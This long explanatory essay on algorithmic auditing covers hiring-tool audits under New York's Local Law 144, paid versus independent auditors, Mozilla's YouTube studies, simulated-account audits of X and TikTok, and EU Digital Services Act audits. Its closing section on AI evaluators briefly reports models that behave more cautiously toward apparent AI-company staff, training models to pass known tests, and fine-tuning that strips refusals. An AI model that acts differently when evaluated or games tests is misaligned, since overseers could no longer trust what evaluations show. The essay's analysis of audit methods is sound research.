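The law requires employers to post their audit results, so anyone can look for them. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, early 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have decided that their recruiters had enough say in hiring decisions for the software to fall outside the law's definition. Others may have ignored the law. An outsider can't tell which explanation applies, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and don't have to publish their reasons. The researchers called this result "null compliance".

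The posted audits are also a poor sample of hiring tools. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 loses nothing by publishing it, but one with a ratio of 0.6 would give evidence to anyone considering a discrimination lawsuit. The fine for not publishing, by contrast, is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Good published ratios may therefore reflect which employers chose to publish more than how the tools perform in general.

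Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law, including auditors, for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from vendors and employers, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some saw the job as checking a calculation, while others expected to advise the client on wider risks.

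Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the law's first two years. Applicants can hardly complain about a missing audit if they don't know that software made the decision, and they are least likely to know when the employer breaks the law by not telling them.

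The federal standard behind the impact ratio is also less secure than when the city adopted it. A 2025 executive order put the disparate impact theory under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the consequences for employment law were still unclear.

### Does payment change what auditors find?

Another vendor, HireVue, hired the consulting firm ORCAA to audit it at about the same time as pymetrics' audit. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* compares the two audits. ORCAA reviewed the documents for one of HireVue's assessments and talked to staff and outsiders, but it didn't analyse the company's data or models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the audit report.

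Both vendors paid for their audits, but the Northeastern academics had other income, while ORCAA depended on selling audits. Brookings suggests that this dependence matters because auditors who don't please clients will go out of business. That is plausible, but two audits can't establish it. HireVue may have wanted a narrower audit from the start, in which case it would have hired someone to do one regardless of how the auditor was paid.

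An experiment in India provides much better evidence. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors.

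Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if every reported violation was real, at least 52 of every 93 clean reports, or about 56%, were false. A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant met the limit, since 59% of all plants exceeded it. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

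Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties.

Raji and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the audited firm doesn't pay them. The trial supports that claim, but the reform changed how auditors were paid, selected and checked at the same time. Central payment might have achieved little by itself, because an auditor who doesn't expect anyone to repeat the measurements can save money by making them up.

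Other studies have found similar effects. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested favour lenient garages. In nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers, auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Financial auditors who hope to sell a client other services tend to do worse audits. However, one study of experts who advise on company takeovers found that such hopes had no effect on the quality of their reports.

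### How far the Gujarat result applies to algorithms

In both cases, auditors have the same incentive to please the vendor, because they know that a vendor that dislikes their methods can hire another auditor next year.

Hiring audits may go wrong in a different way from pollution audits. A pollution auditor can write down a false number, and a second technician with the same equipment can expose it. The impact ratio is simple arithmetic, and nobody has shown that hiring auditors falsify it. They have more discretion over earlier choices, such as which jobs to include, whether to pool them, and what counts as being selected. At pymetrics, the arithmetic was correct, and the contract set the important limits on the audit.

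Paying auditors centrally wouldn't remove those limits if the company still set the questions. A useful back-check of a hiring audit would have to start from the employer's original records and repeat the choices made in the audit as well as the calculations. It would also need a rule for deciding which choices are acceptable, whereas the Gujarat technicians only had to measure the same chimney.

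The plants also faced a legal pollution limit and a regulator that could punish them for exceeding it, so more honest reports led to cleaner air. Under Local Law 144, an employer that publishes a terrible ratio doesn't have to change anything, so more honest auditors might make the figures more accurate without improving anything for applicants.

### Proposals for choosing and checking auditors

*Outsider Oversight* draws on the history of auditing in finance, medicine, food and environmental protection. It mainly proposes that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the fee. An oversight board would set rules for auditors and discipline those who break them. It could ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The model is the board that the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the accounting scandal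 at the energy company Enron.

The board could also require companies to change auditors regularly. The evidence for this is mixed, since a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but needs time to learn how the company's data works.

Raji and colleagues also want a public register of audit results, with secrets removed. If one had existed for Local Law 144, the students could have checked one list instead of searching 391 websites. A national system for reporting harm would help regulators decide whom to audit, although the people treated worst aren't always the most likely to complain. Auditors would get supervised access to systems, which would protect trade secrets better than handing over the code.

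All of this is expensive. One study put the average cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the financial-reporting law passed after Enron, at $2.2 million per listed company. A start-up the size of pymetrics might struggle to pay even a fraction of that. A company that can refuse an audit may well do so if it can't choose the auditor, so central selection makes most sense where audits are compulsory.

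Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people and held ten interviews to find out what auditors think should change. Their field scan, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, with the main findings published so that others can review them. It also recommends telling people when an algorithm makes a decision about them and involving those most at risk of harm in the audit. Involving rejected applicants might have changed the pymetrics audit more than different funding would have, because they would probably have asked what the games had to do with the job.

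### Auditing against fixed criteria

One way to keep clients from influencing an audit by shaping its questions is to fix the questions in advance. Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", modelled on the audit of a company's accounts. The auditor checks a system against a public list of requirements, publishes whether it met each one, and gives an overall pass or fail. Because every company faces the same list, readers can compare results, and a vendor gains less by looking for a sympathetic auditor.

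They drew up 14 main criteria for Local Law 144. Eight concern the calculation of impact ratios, including how the company defined its data and what it counted as a good outcome. Three require somebody in the company to be responsible for the risk of bias, with defined duties and evidence that they were carried out. The last three require an assessment of how the tool could cause bias in practice. For example, a tool may rank candidates fairly overall, but if recruiters rarely look beyond the first page of results, the audit should examine who appears on that page.

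The company normally runs the tests itself and submits evidence, and the auditor checks whether the evidence is sufficient and true, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues argue that this keeps auditors from judging their own work and costs less when a company has many algorithms. They accept that direct testing by the auditor protects better against rubber-stamping. Their firm sells this kind of audit, so it has an interest in the method becoming the norm.

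Research on other kinds of audit gives some support to fixed rules. Food inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and training with peer review made them more consistent. When Belgium moved to more rule-based financial audits, errors fell. But Raji and colleagues also cite evidence that very detailed standards encourage auditors to follow a checklist and stop thinking about unusual cases.

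A fixed list also gives whoever writes it a great deal of power. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that companies may shape the standards to suit themselves. None of their 14 main criteria requires a separate ratio for each job, or evidence that the tool predicts job performance. A regulator that wrote its own list could require both.

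## YouTube and TikTok: volunteers' data, simulated accounts and legally required audits

YouTube and TikTok give every user a different feed and keep adjusting it to what that person watches, so no single feed represents the whole system. An auditor who has a hiring tool's records can count the scores it gave applicants, but only the companies can see all the feeds on YouTube and TikTok. Outsiders can collect feeds from volunteers or from accounts they create themselves. In the European Union, the largest platforms must also pay a firm to audit them every year.

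### What Mozilla's volunteers regretted watching

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, began collecting stories in 2019 about YouTube leading people to disturbing videos. It then built RegretsReporter, a browser extension that lets people report such videos when they see them. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed it, and between July 2020 and May 2021 they sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries.

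Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that volunteers could decide for themselves what counted as a bad experience. Research assistants from the University of Exeter then compared reported videos with YouTube's published rules. They estimated that YouTube should not host or should not recommend 12.2% of them (95% interval 10.4% to 14.2%), most often because of misinformation. The other reports recorded a bad experience but no obvious breach of the rules.

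Some individual reports are informative by themselves. A volunteer who mostly watched wilderness survival videos kept getting recommendations for extreme right-wing channels. By June 2021, 189 of the videos that YouTube had recommended to volunteers were no longer on the site. YouTube had removed several of them for breaking its own rules, which is good evidence that it sometimes recommended videos it didn't allow.

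The extension also recorded how many videos the volunteers watched, even if they never sent a report. Mozilla could therefore calculate the rate of regrets per video watched, which nobody could do with the complaints about Yelp. Volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla puts the difference at 40%, but it is closer to 45% when calculated from these two rates.

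Mozilla also stressed that 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos. That figure is much weaker evidence, because YouTube had said that recommendations account for at least 70% of viewing time. If the volunteers had typical viewing habits, recommended videos would make up roughly 70% of the reports even if they were no worse than other videos.

When Mozilla knew what a volunteer had been watching before a regretted recommendation, the recommendation was completely unrelated to it in 43.3% of cases. But Mozilla gives no such figure for recommendations that nobody regretted, which might be unrelated just as often.

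### How self-selection affected the results

The volunteers selected themselves twice, by installing the extension and then by deciding to report something. Only 1,662 of them, or 4.4%, sent a report. htxt.co.za's *Mozilla’s crowdsourced report about YouTube raises concerns* (2021) quotes Mozilla's acknowledgement that its volunteers are "a particular group of people" and that its findings may not generalise.

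Comparing recommendations with searches avoids part of this problem, since the same group of people used both. But Mozilla had recruited them to investigate YouTube's recommendations, so they may have been quicker to report a bad recommendation than a bad search result. They may also have blamed themselves for videos they had searched for, and so reported fewer of them.

The comparison between countries is weaker. The regret rate was 17.5 per 10,000 videos in countries where English isn't the main language and 11.0 in English-speaking ones. A real difference is plausible, because YouTube had introduced some of its measures against harmful videos in English-speaking countries first. But the gap could also arise entirely from volunteers in the other countries being 1.6 times as likely to report a bad video. Mozilla mentions cultural differences in reporting as a possible explanation.

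Mozilla's margins of error for these rates (16.8 to 18.3 and 10.4 to 11.7) are also too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if every report came from a different person, but those who reported anything averaged two reports each.

A comparison with YouTube's own figures suggests that Mozilla's volunteers left many bad videos unreported. YouTube estimates that about 17 in every 10,000 views are of videos that break its rules. Mozilla found this estimate somewhat reassuring because the volunteers' regret rate was no higher. But if 12.2% of the regretted recommendations were unsuitable for YouTube, the volunteers reported about 1.7 such videos per 10,000 watched, a tenth of YouTube's figure. The volunteers may also have come across fewer of these videos than other people did, or the research assistants may have been more lenient than YouTube's reviewers.

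### A randomised test of YouTube's feedback buttons

Mozilla's next study, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), tested whether YouTube stops recommending things when users tell it to. It used data from 22,722 RegretsReporter volunteers. According to Mozilla, the data covered 567,880,195 recommended videos, making this the largest experimental audit of YouTube by independent researchers.

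The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* explains that what the button did depended on the volunteer's group. In four groups, it sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the control group, it did nothing. Mozilla describes the study as a randomised controlled experiment, so on average the groups differed only in the signal sent.

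The control group matters because unwanted recommendations can fade by themselves. Someone who watches one video about back pain may get a week of similar suggestions and then no more, whichever button they press. To allow for this, the researchers could compare each group with the control group:

share prevented = 1 − (unwanted recommendations with the signal / unwanted recommendations in the control group)

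Engadget reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 29% for removing a video from the watch history, 12% for "Dislike" and 11% for "Not interested". Mozilla called the overall effect "small and inadequate". "Small" is a fair description of the last two results, but whether 43% is inadequate depends on what people expect from a button meant to block only one channel.

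Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 of the participants, and TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reported that 39.3% of participants saw no change in their recommendations. A survey can't replace the experiment here, because people probably won't notice if a button cuts their unwanted recommendations from nine a week to eight, which is about the effect "Not interested" had.

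Self-selection was less of a problem for this study than for the first. Mozilla's volunteers may have been unusually annoyed with YouTube, but random assignment spread the annoyed ones evenly across the groups. The percentages could still differ for other people, for instance if YouTube gives less weight to feedback from someone who watches very little. The experiment also can't be used to estimate how many bad recommendations the average user gets, because the volunteers were not a random sample of users.

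Both studies were user-assisted, but volunteers had more say in the first. They decided what counted as a regret, and the range of their complaints became one of the findings. In the second, they chose which videos to reject, while Mozilla chose the research question and what to measure.

### Training a simulated account

Volunteers who differ in age often differ in tastes and habits too. If a 60-year-old and a 20-year-old see different videos, the platform may be responding to their ages or to what each has clicked on. With simulated accounts, an auditor can keep the clicks the same and change only the age.

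Auditors train an account by giving it a history for the platform to respond to. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways of doing this. On YouTube, a team led by Haroon gave simulated accounts politically slanted viewing histories and tracked what the site recommended. Other researchers write a script that controls what the account watches or clicks during the test. In either case, the auditor saves everything the platform shows, classifies it, and compares accounts that differ in one respect.

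The auditor also knows a simulated account's complete history, which few real users could reconstruct for their own accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. TikTok attached "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. A real user might have assumed they had forgotten a comment, but the researchers knew there had been none.

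Results for simulated accounts can differ from those for real users because the accounts are new, with narrow interests and regular behaviour. An account that likes every baking video and skips everything else gives the platform a much clearer signal than a person who likes baking but also watches football, falls asleep during a video and follows links from friends. The platform may therefore personalise the simulated account's feed more strongly. Solarova and colleagues add that seemingly small choices, such as session length, can change an audit's conclusion, and that researchers have had trouble replicating such audits.

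### AI agents as users of X

Morosini and colleagues replaced the script with a language model, GPT-4o, and tested it on X rather than on a video platform. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, home city, race, education and political outlook drawn from US survey and census data. They ran 80 accounts for each persona, 1,120 in all. The model received the text of every post and, acting as the account's persona, chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it.

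The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on X's algorithmic "For You" feed and half on "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse order of time. The researchers measured the difference as

amplification = (share of posts in For You / share of posts in Following − 1) × 100%

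The share of toxic posts was 39% higher in For You (95% interval 14% to 70%), up from 3.9% to about 5.4%. The share of political posts rose by only 14%, but from 38% to about 43%, so they account for more of the change in what people saw. The share of right-leaning posts rose by 23%, with no clear change for left-leaning ones.

Toxic posts rose by 80% from the Following feed to the For You feed for left-leaning personas and barely changed for right-leaning ones. Differences between the personas' Following feeds could explain part of that contrast. GPT-4o chose whom each account followed, and if it chose politer accounts for the left-leaning personas, the same For You feed would look more toxic by comparison. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the ratio reflects every difference between the feeds, not only X's ranking.

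The team then tested whether X responds to who a user appears to be. Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile, and three other groups of 20 displayed a different age, gender or location. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same. If Y is some property of the feed, such as its share of toxic posts, the quantity of interest is

effect = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where s₀ and s₁ are two versions of the profile, π is the rule by which the account behaves, and E stands for the average. A study of real users can't isolate this effect, because π changes along with s.

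Averaged over all personas, the profile details had little effect. Two of 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Tests of all the persona effects together also rejected the hypothesis that the details made no difference. Displaying an older age may therefore increase some content for one kind of user and reduce it for another, so that the effects cancel out in the average. With only 20 accounts per group, the study can't reliably identify which personas were affected.

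Morosini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o need not behave exactly like a person, because any bias it has affects both versions of a profile and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This works if the bias adds the same amount to both feeds. But the researchers told the agents to engage actively at least once every five posts, which many people don't. If frequent likes lead X to rely more on an account's history and less on its stated age, the effect of age on less active users could be larger than the experiment found. The amplification figures depend even more on how the agents behaved, and they come from new accounts in an exceptionally political month.

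### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on "very large online platforms", a category that includes YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Article 34 requires an internal audit, in which each company assesses the risks its own service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, elections and public health. The company must then reduce those risks.

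Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of how well the platform meets its obligations. The auditor's report goes to the European Commission, which can act on any failings. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, so in practice this is a commissioned audit. The same arrangement made pollution auditors in Gujarat lenient. The rules require evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable, but they don't specify an acceptable error rate or a minimum number of tests.

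Article 40 lets vetted researchers get data from the platforms, so people the platforms don't pay can study the same risks.

### What the first paid audits concluded

Solarova and colleagues examined four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors checked compliance with three rules. Platforms must let users change how their recommendations are selected. They may not use profiling to target adverts at people they know to be under 18, or target adverts at anyone using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation.

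| | Control over recommendations | Protection of minors | Sensitive data in adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" | Found that advertisers can't select sensitive categories |
| Facebook and Instagram (EY) | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Accepted the age that users had stated | Noted that contracts make whoever controls the data responsible for it |
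| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of an open Commission case | Tested whether TikTok blocks adverts containing banned keywords |

These checks differ too much for a reader to compare the platforms. For YouTube, EY tested whether the settings changed the recommendations but didn't report by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed only that a control existed, not that it had any effect. Mozilla's experiment had measured how much YouTube's feedback buttons changed recommendations two years earlier.

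The checks on advertising have a similar weakness. An advertiser who can't select "diabetes" might still reach diabetics by selecting an interest in sugar-free recipes. Blocking a word or removing a menu option doesn't show whether this happens.

According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted they lacked evidence, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite similar difficulties. For example, EY published no method or figures to support its statement about YouTube's accuracy. The researchers suggest that the conclusions may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' conduct.

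Four reports can't establish that, though it is plausible. KPMG audited only TikTok, so it is unclear whether KPMG was stricter than EY or TikTok was harder to audit. If the platform has to prove that it complies, an auditor is also right to refuse a clean result when evidence is missing. The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing figures. They recommend automated tests of platforms as the remedy, and they also develop such tests themselves.

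They don't propose to abolish the paid audits. Besides algorithms, these audits cover security, moderation policies and management, which simulated accounts can't examine.

### Testing TikTok's adverts to teenagers

Several of the same researchers then ran a test of this kind to see whether TikTok personalises commercial videos for minors (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026, *The DSA's Blind Spot*). The Act counts a video as an advert only if someone pays the platform to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer instead, the Act's ban on profiling minors for advertising doesn't apply to the video.

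The team created pairs of accounts with the same gender and interest, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. All of them connected through Germany, and the date of birth given at registration was the only sign of age. The three pairs' interests were beauty, fitness and gaming. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, for politics, because its videos were hard to classify.

Training took a day. Each account searched for its topic, and a language model picked out the relevant videos. The account watched these to the end, liked them and saved them, until it had watched 25 or considered 51. It then spent an hour a day on its TikTok feed for ten days in December 2025, handling videos on its topic the same way and skipping the rest. The two accounts in each pair ran at the same time.

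Another model looked at three frames from each of the 7,095 videos that TikTok showed. It sorted them into formal adverts, promotions labelled by their creators, unlabelled promotions and other videos. When two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand, they agreed with the model about 90% and 88% of the time. To measure personalisation, they calculated

profiling effect = share of an account's adverts that match its interest − share on the same topic among adverts shown to accounts of the same age group with other interests

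They did this once for formal adverts and once for creators' promotions. The last column below gives the second term for creators' promotions.

| Account | Formal adverts matching its interest | Creators' promotions matching its interest | Promotions on that topic shown to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 5.6% |
| Beauty, 21 | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 (64%) | 3.7% |
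| Fitness, 17 | None shown | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5.2% |
| Fitness, 20 | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 (92%) | 24.6% |
| Gaming, 16 | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0% |
| Gaming, 21 | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 (88%) | 0.8% |

Formal adverts made up about 1% of the videos shown to the minors and 11% of those shown to the adults, although in the beauty pair the minor saw more of them. The team concluded that TikTok complies with the ban. But the ban concerns profiling, not the number of adverts, and the three minors saw only 28 formal adverts between them. The gaming account's three matches out of seven counted as significant profiling in the researchers' own test. They set the result aside because the numbers were so small. That was reasonable, since an exact test for small samples gives a p-value of about 0.08. The data are consistent with compliance, but 28 adverts are too few to rule out moderate profiling.

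The evidence on creators' promotions is much stronger. Of the 237 that the minors saw, 217 matched their interests, and the profiling effect was between 84 and 93 percentage points. Creators had labelled only 14 of the 237 as commercial.

The researchers emphasise that this effect is five to eight times as large as the one for formal adverts shown to adults. That comparison changes both the viewer's age and the type of video. For the same type of video, the effect on adults was 60 to 87 points, so most of the contrast comes from how TikTok distributes creators' videos to viewers of all ages.

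The result also doesn't mean that TikTok singles out promotions for targeting, because an account that likes every beauty video will get a feed full of beauty videos, including some promotions. Finding out whether TikTok treats promotions differently would require knowing how many of the non-commercial videos matched too. But the legal argument doesn't depend on this. A 16-year-old interested in make-up received a stream of personalised and mostly unlabelled marketing, which the Act doesn't prohibit.

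The study used only one TikTok account for each combination of age and interest, whereas the audit of X used 20 in each group. Two identical accounts might have received different feeds, and the significance tests don't account for that variation because they treat every advert as independent. Such variation can hardly explain an 84-point effect that recurs across topics, but it makes smaller differences between the minors and the adults uncertain.

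Because the accounts gave the ages they were simulating, the test couldn't show what TikTok does with a 14-year-old who claims to be 20. The paid audits help little here. EY accepted stated ages at Facebook and Instagram and gave no figures for YouTube's age checks, and KPMG didn't examine TikTok's age checks.

A behavioural test also needs a sensible rule for reaching a verdict. *Beyond the Checkbox*, by Solarova and colleagues, outlines a similar test and proposes that auditors conclude a platform is profiling minors unless minors see significantly fewer personalised adverts than adults do. Under that rule, a platform is more likely to fail a smaller test, because a test with very few accounts rarely finds a significant difference. Auditors should instead set the largest acceptable profiling effect in advance and run enough accounts to measure it.

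### Hacohen's case for auditing through users

In the draft of *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* (2023), the legal scholar Uri Hacohen argues that auditors need to be independent of a platform's information as well as its money. A company has full access to its own systems but little motivation to expose their faults, while outsiders have the motivation but lack the access. Even when the law makes a platform share data with outsiders, the platform still produces and controls that data. An outside audit based on it may even do harm by giving the platform an undeserved seal of approval.

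Users know what they typed and clicked, and they can see what the platform returned. If enough of them pool their records, they can partly rebuild the data that the platform withholds. The abstract of the published version of *User-based algorithmic auditing* (Hacohen, 2025) calls such audits "impartial and entirely independent of the audited platforms". The draft uses "user-based" for audits that users lead and for those in which they assist experts, so the term covers both of Mozilla's studies.

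The TikTok study shows the risk of relying on official data. TikTok's public library of commercial content includes creators' promotions only if the creators have labelled them. A researcher using only the library would have missed 223 of the 237 promotions that the three minors saw.

The TikTok researchers had no volunteers, which shows that outsiders can escape a platform's control of information without users' help. Hacohen's draft mentions simulated accounts as another method for outsiders, and claims only that user-based audits are "more impartial" than other third-party audits. Simulated accounts share the advantage that Hacohen values, since their data come from the feed itself, but users' data also show how real people behave.

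Auditors independent of the platform aren't necessarily impartial either. Mozilla had campaigned against YouTube's secrecy before it built RegretsReporter, and its Firefox browser competes with Chrome, which Google owns along with YouTube. Mozilla presented the 71% figure in the way most damaging to YouTube. Readers could spot the weakness in this presentation because Mozilla also published YouTube's statement about viewing time.

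Hacohen's draft also overstates what user-led audits have found. It says users "revealed" that Yelp manipulated its review filter, but the business owners never proved this. It also credits participants in the DeVos study of Google Images with finding more than 150 "actual biases", but fewer than half of their reports described a problem as both algorithmic and harmful.

Some questions still require the platform's records. The regretted videos that later disappeared from YouTube had 160 million views, but Mozilla couldn't tell how many of those came from recommendations. At a US Senate hearing in April 2021, YouTube's representative would not commit to publishing how often it recommends each video. No realistic number of volunteers could supply those counts, but their data could help check them if YouTube published them. Hacohen also recommends user data for this purpose.

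### When platforms block the collection

Platforms can block researchers from collecting data even when users volunteer it. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that sent researchers the adverts Facebook had shown them and information on how advertisers had targeted them. AlgorithmWatch used a similar extension with 1,500 volunteers to study how Instagram ranks pictures and videos. Hacohen reports that Meta, which owns both services, blocked the projects for allegedly breaking its terms of service and other rules. AlgorithmWatch ended its project in 2021 after what it described as threats from Facebook.

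These cases count against the claim of complete independence. Meta didn't supply the volunteers' data, so it couldn't alter them before researchers saw them, but it could stop the collection. User-based audits are therefore harder to falsify than audits of company data, but easier to stop. If a platform supplies a flattering dataset, the auditor may unknowingly publish a false reassurance, whereas if it blocks an extension, everyone can see that the audit ended early.

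Not every platform stops audits that use volunteers' data. Mozilla completed two large studies of YouTube with RegretsReporter. But an auditor can't know in advance whether a platform will stop an audit, and the company making that decision has an interest in the result.

According to Hacohen, Meta's terms ban automated data collection without permission, accounts created only for research, and helping anyone else to do either. Some of the legal concern behind such rules is justified, because a volunteer's feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part, and European privacy law may protect those friends. The concern is weaker for adverts, which companies pay to show people.

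Researchers have found ways around the restrictions, but with drawbacks. In Israel, Anat Ben-David built an archive of political Facebook adverts from screenshots that anonymous users sent in, and converted the images into searchable text. A platform can hardly prevent screenshots, but people have to take them one at a time, so the archive grows slowly and contains only what somebody thought worth capturing.

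Simulated accounts face similar obstacles. On X, Morosini and colleagues added pauses between actions, gave each account an IP address in its stated home city and automated the recovery of locked accounts. They relied on a 2018 US court decision and advice from a law clinic. The TikTok team acknowledged that its accounts might violate the platform's terms, but argued that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act permits this for research on systemic risks. That provision deals with researchers' access to publicly visible data, so it is debatable whether it also covers fake accounts.

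Hacohen wants lawmakers to protect researchers from legal action when they work with users, and to make platforms share data. Each measure supports the other, since researchers need their own evidence to check whether the shared data are complete. But legal protection alone wouldn't persuade enough people to take part. Hacohen therefore suggests that governments fund such projects, or appoint auditors with a legal duty to act in users' interests and encourage or even oblige users to share data with them. Compulsory sharing would largely remove the self-selection that weakened Mozilla's regret rates, but it would force people to reveal what they watch.

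## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Volunteers' feeds and simulated accounts show what a platform sends its users, but not what its staff knew or what its own tests found. In late 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices and see some of this internal information. These evaluators see far more than the auditors of facial analysis did, but the companies have a say in what the evaluators publish.

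### What queries alone can't establish

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs to a language model, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures triggered by unusual inputs. They also can't distinguish the model's behavior from that of the software around it. If a chatbot doesn't explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone later steals the model and runs it without the filter.

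Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because they often don't match how it reached the answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Access to a model's internals makes the search for failures much faster. Let f(x) be a score for how badly a system behaves on input x. With black-box access, an auditor can estimate the effect of one number in the input by raising it by a small amount h and comparing the results:

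slope for number i ≈ (f(x with number i raised by h) − f(x)) / h

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so measuring every slope this way takes about 150,000 queries, and the auditor must repeat the measurements after each change to the picture. With white-box access, a single calculation through the model gives all the slopes. Some black-box methods need fewer queries but give rougher estimates. The method is harder to use on text because an auditor can't change a word by a small amount, though researchers have found workable approximations.

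Outsiders can get part of this benefit without permission. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed models, were first developed on open ones.

A model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. Even if thousands of answers show no adjustment, the auditor may have missed the topics where it happens. An auditor with white-box access can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be using that information. But the classifier may fail because it is too simple, and if it succeeds, the model still may not use the information in its answers. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect, and thorough analysis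 of large models remains an unsolved problem.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often retain the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further, can almost entirely undo the refusals with a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore find out what someone who stole it, or a customer allowed to fine-tune it, could get from it.

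Auditors who can read a developer's documents can check its reasoning as well as its product. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that querying Claude could not have revealed. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation since the model's release.

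Cen and Alur argue that black-box testing is less risky than deeper access, suits any type of model, and gives results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The last claim now looks less certain. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to, even on the same task. Krywko writes in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that answers to employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. Evaluators who test a model from inside a company may therefore see more careful behaviour than the public does.

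### Keeping secrets while letting auditors in

The main objection to deeper access is that a model or a trade secret might leak, which could help competitors or criminals. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- Technical: the auditor runs tests through an interface that never releases the model's parameters, or develops them on a mock model and submits them to run on the real one.
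- Physical: the auditor works at the company, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites.
- Legal: confidentiality agreements and professional rules bind the auditor, as they do in finance.

Protecting a model's parameters by technical means is difficult, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some combinations of internal numbers. Companies would need a way to challenge particular requests, and someone to rule on those challenges.

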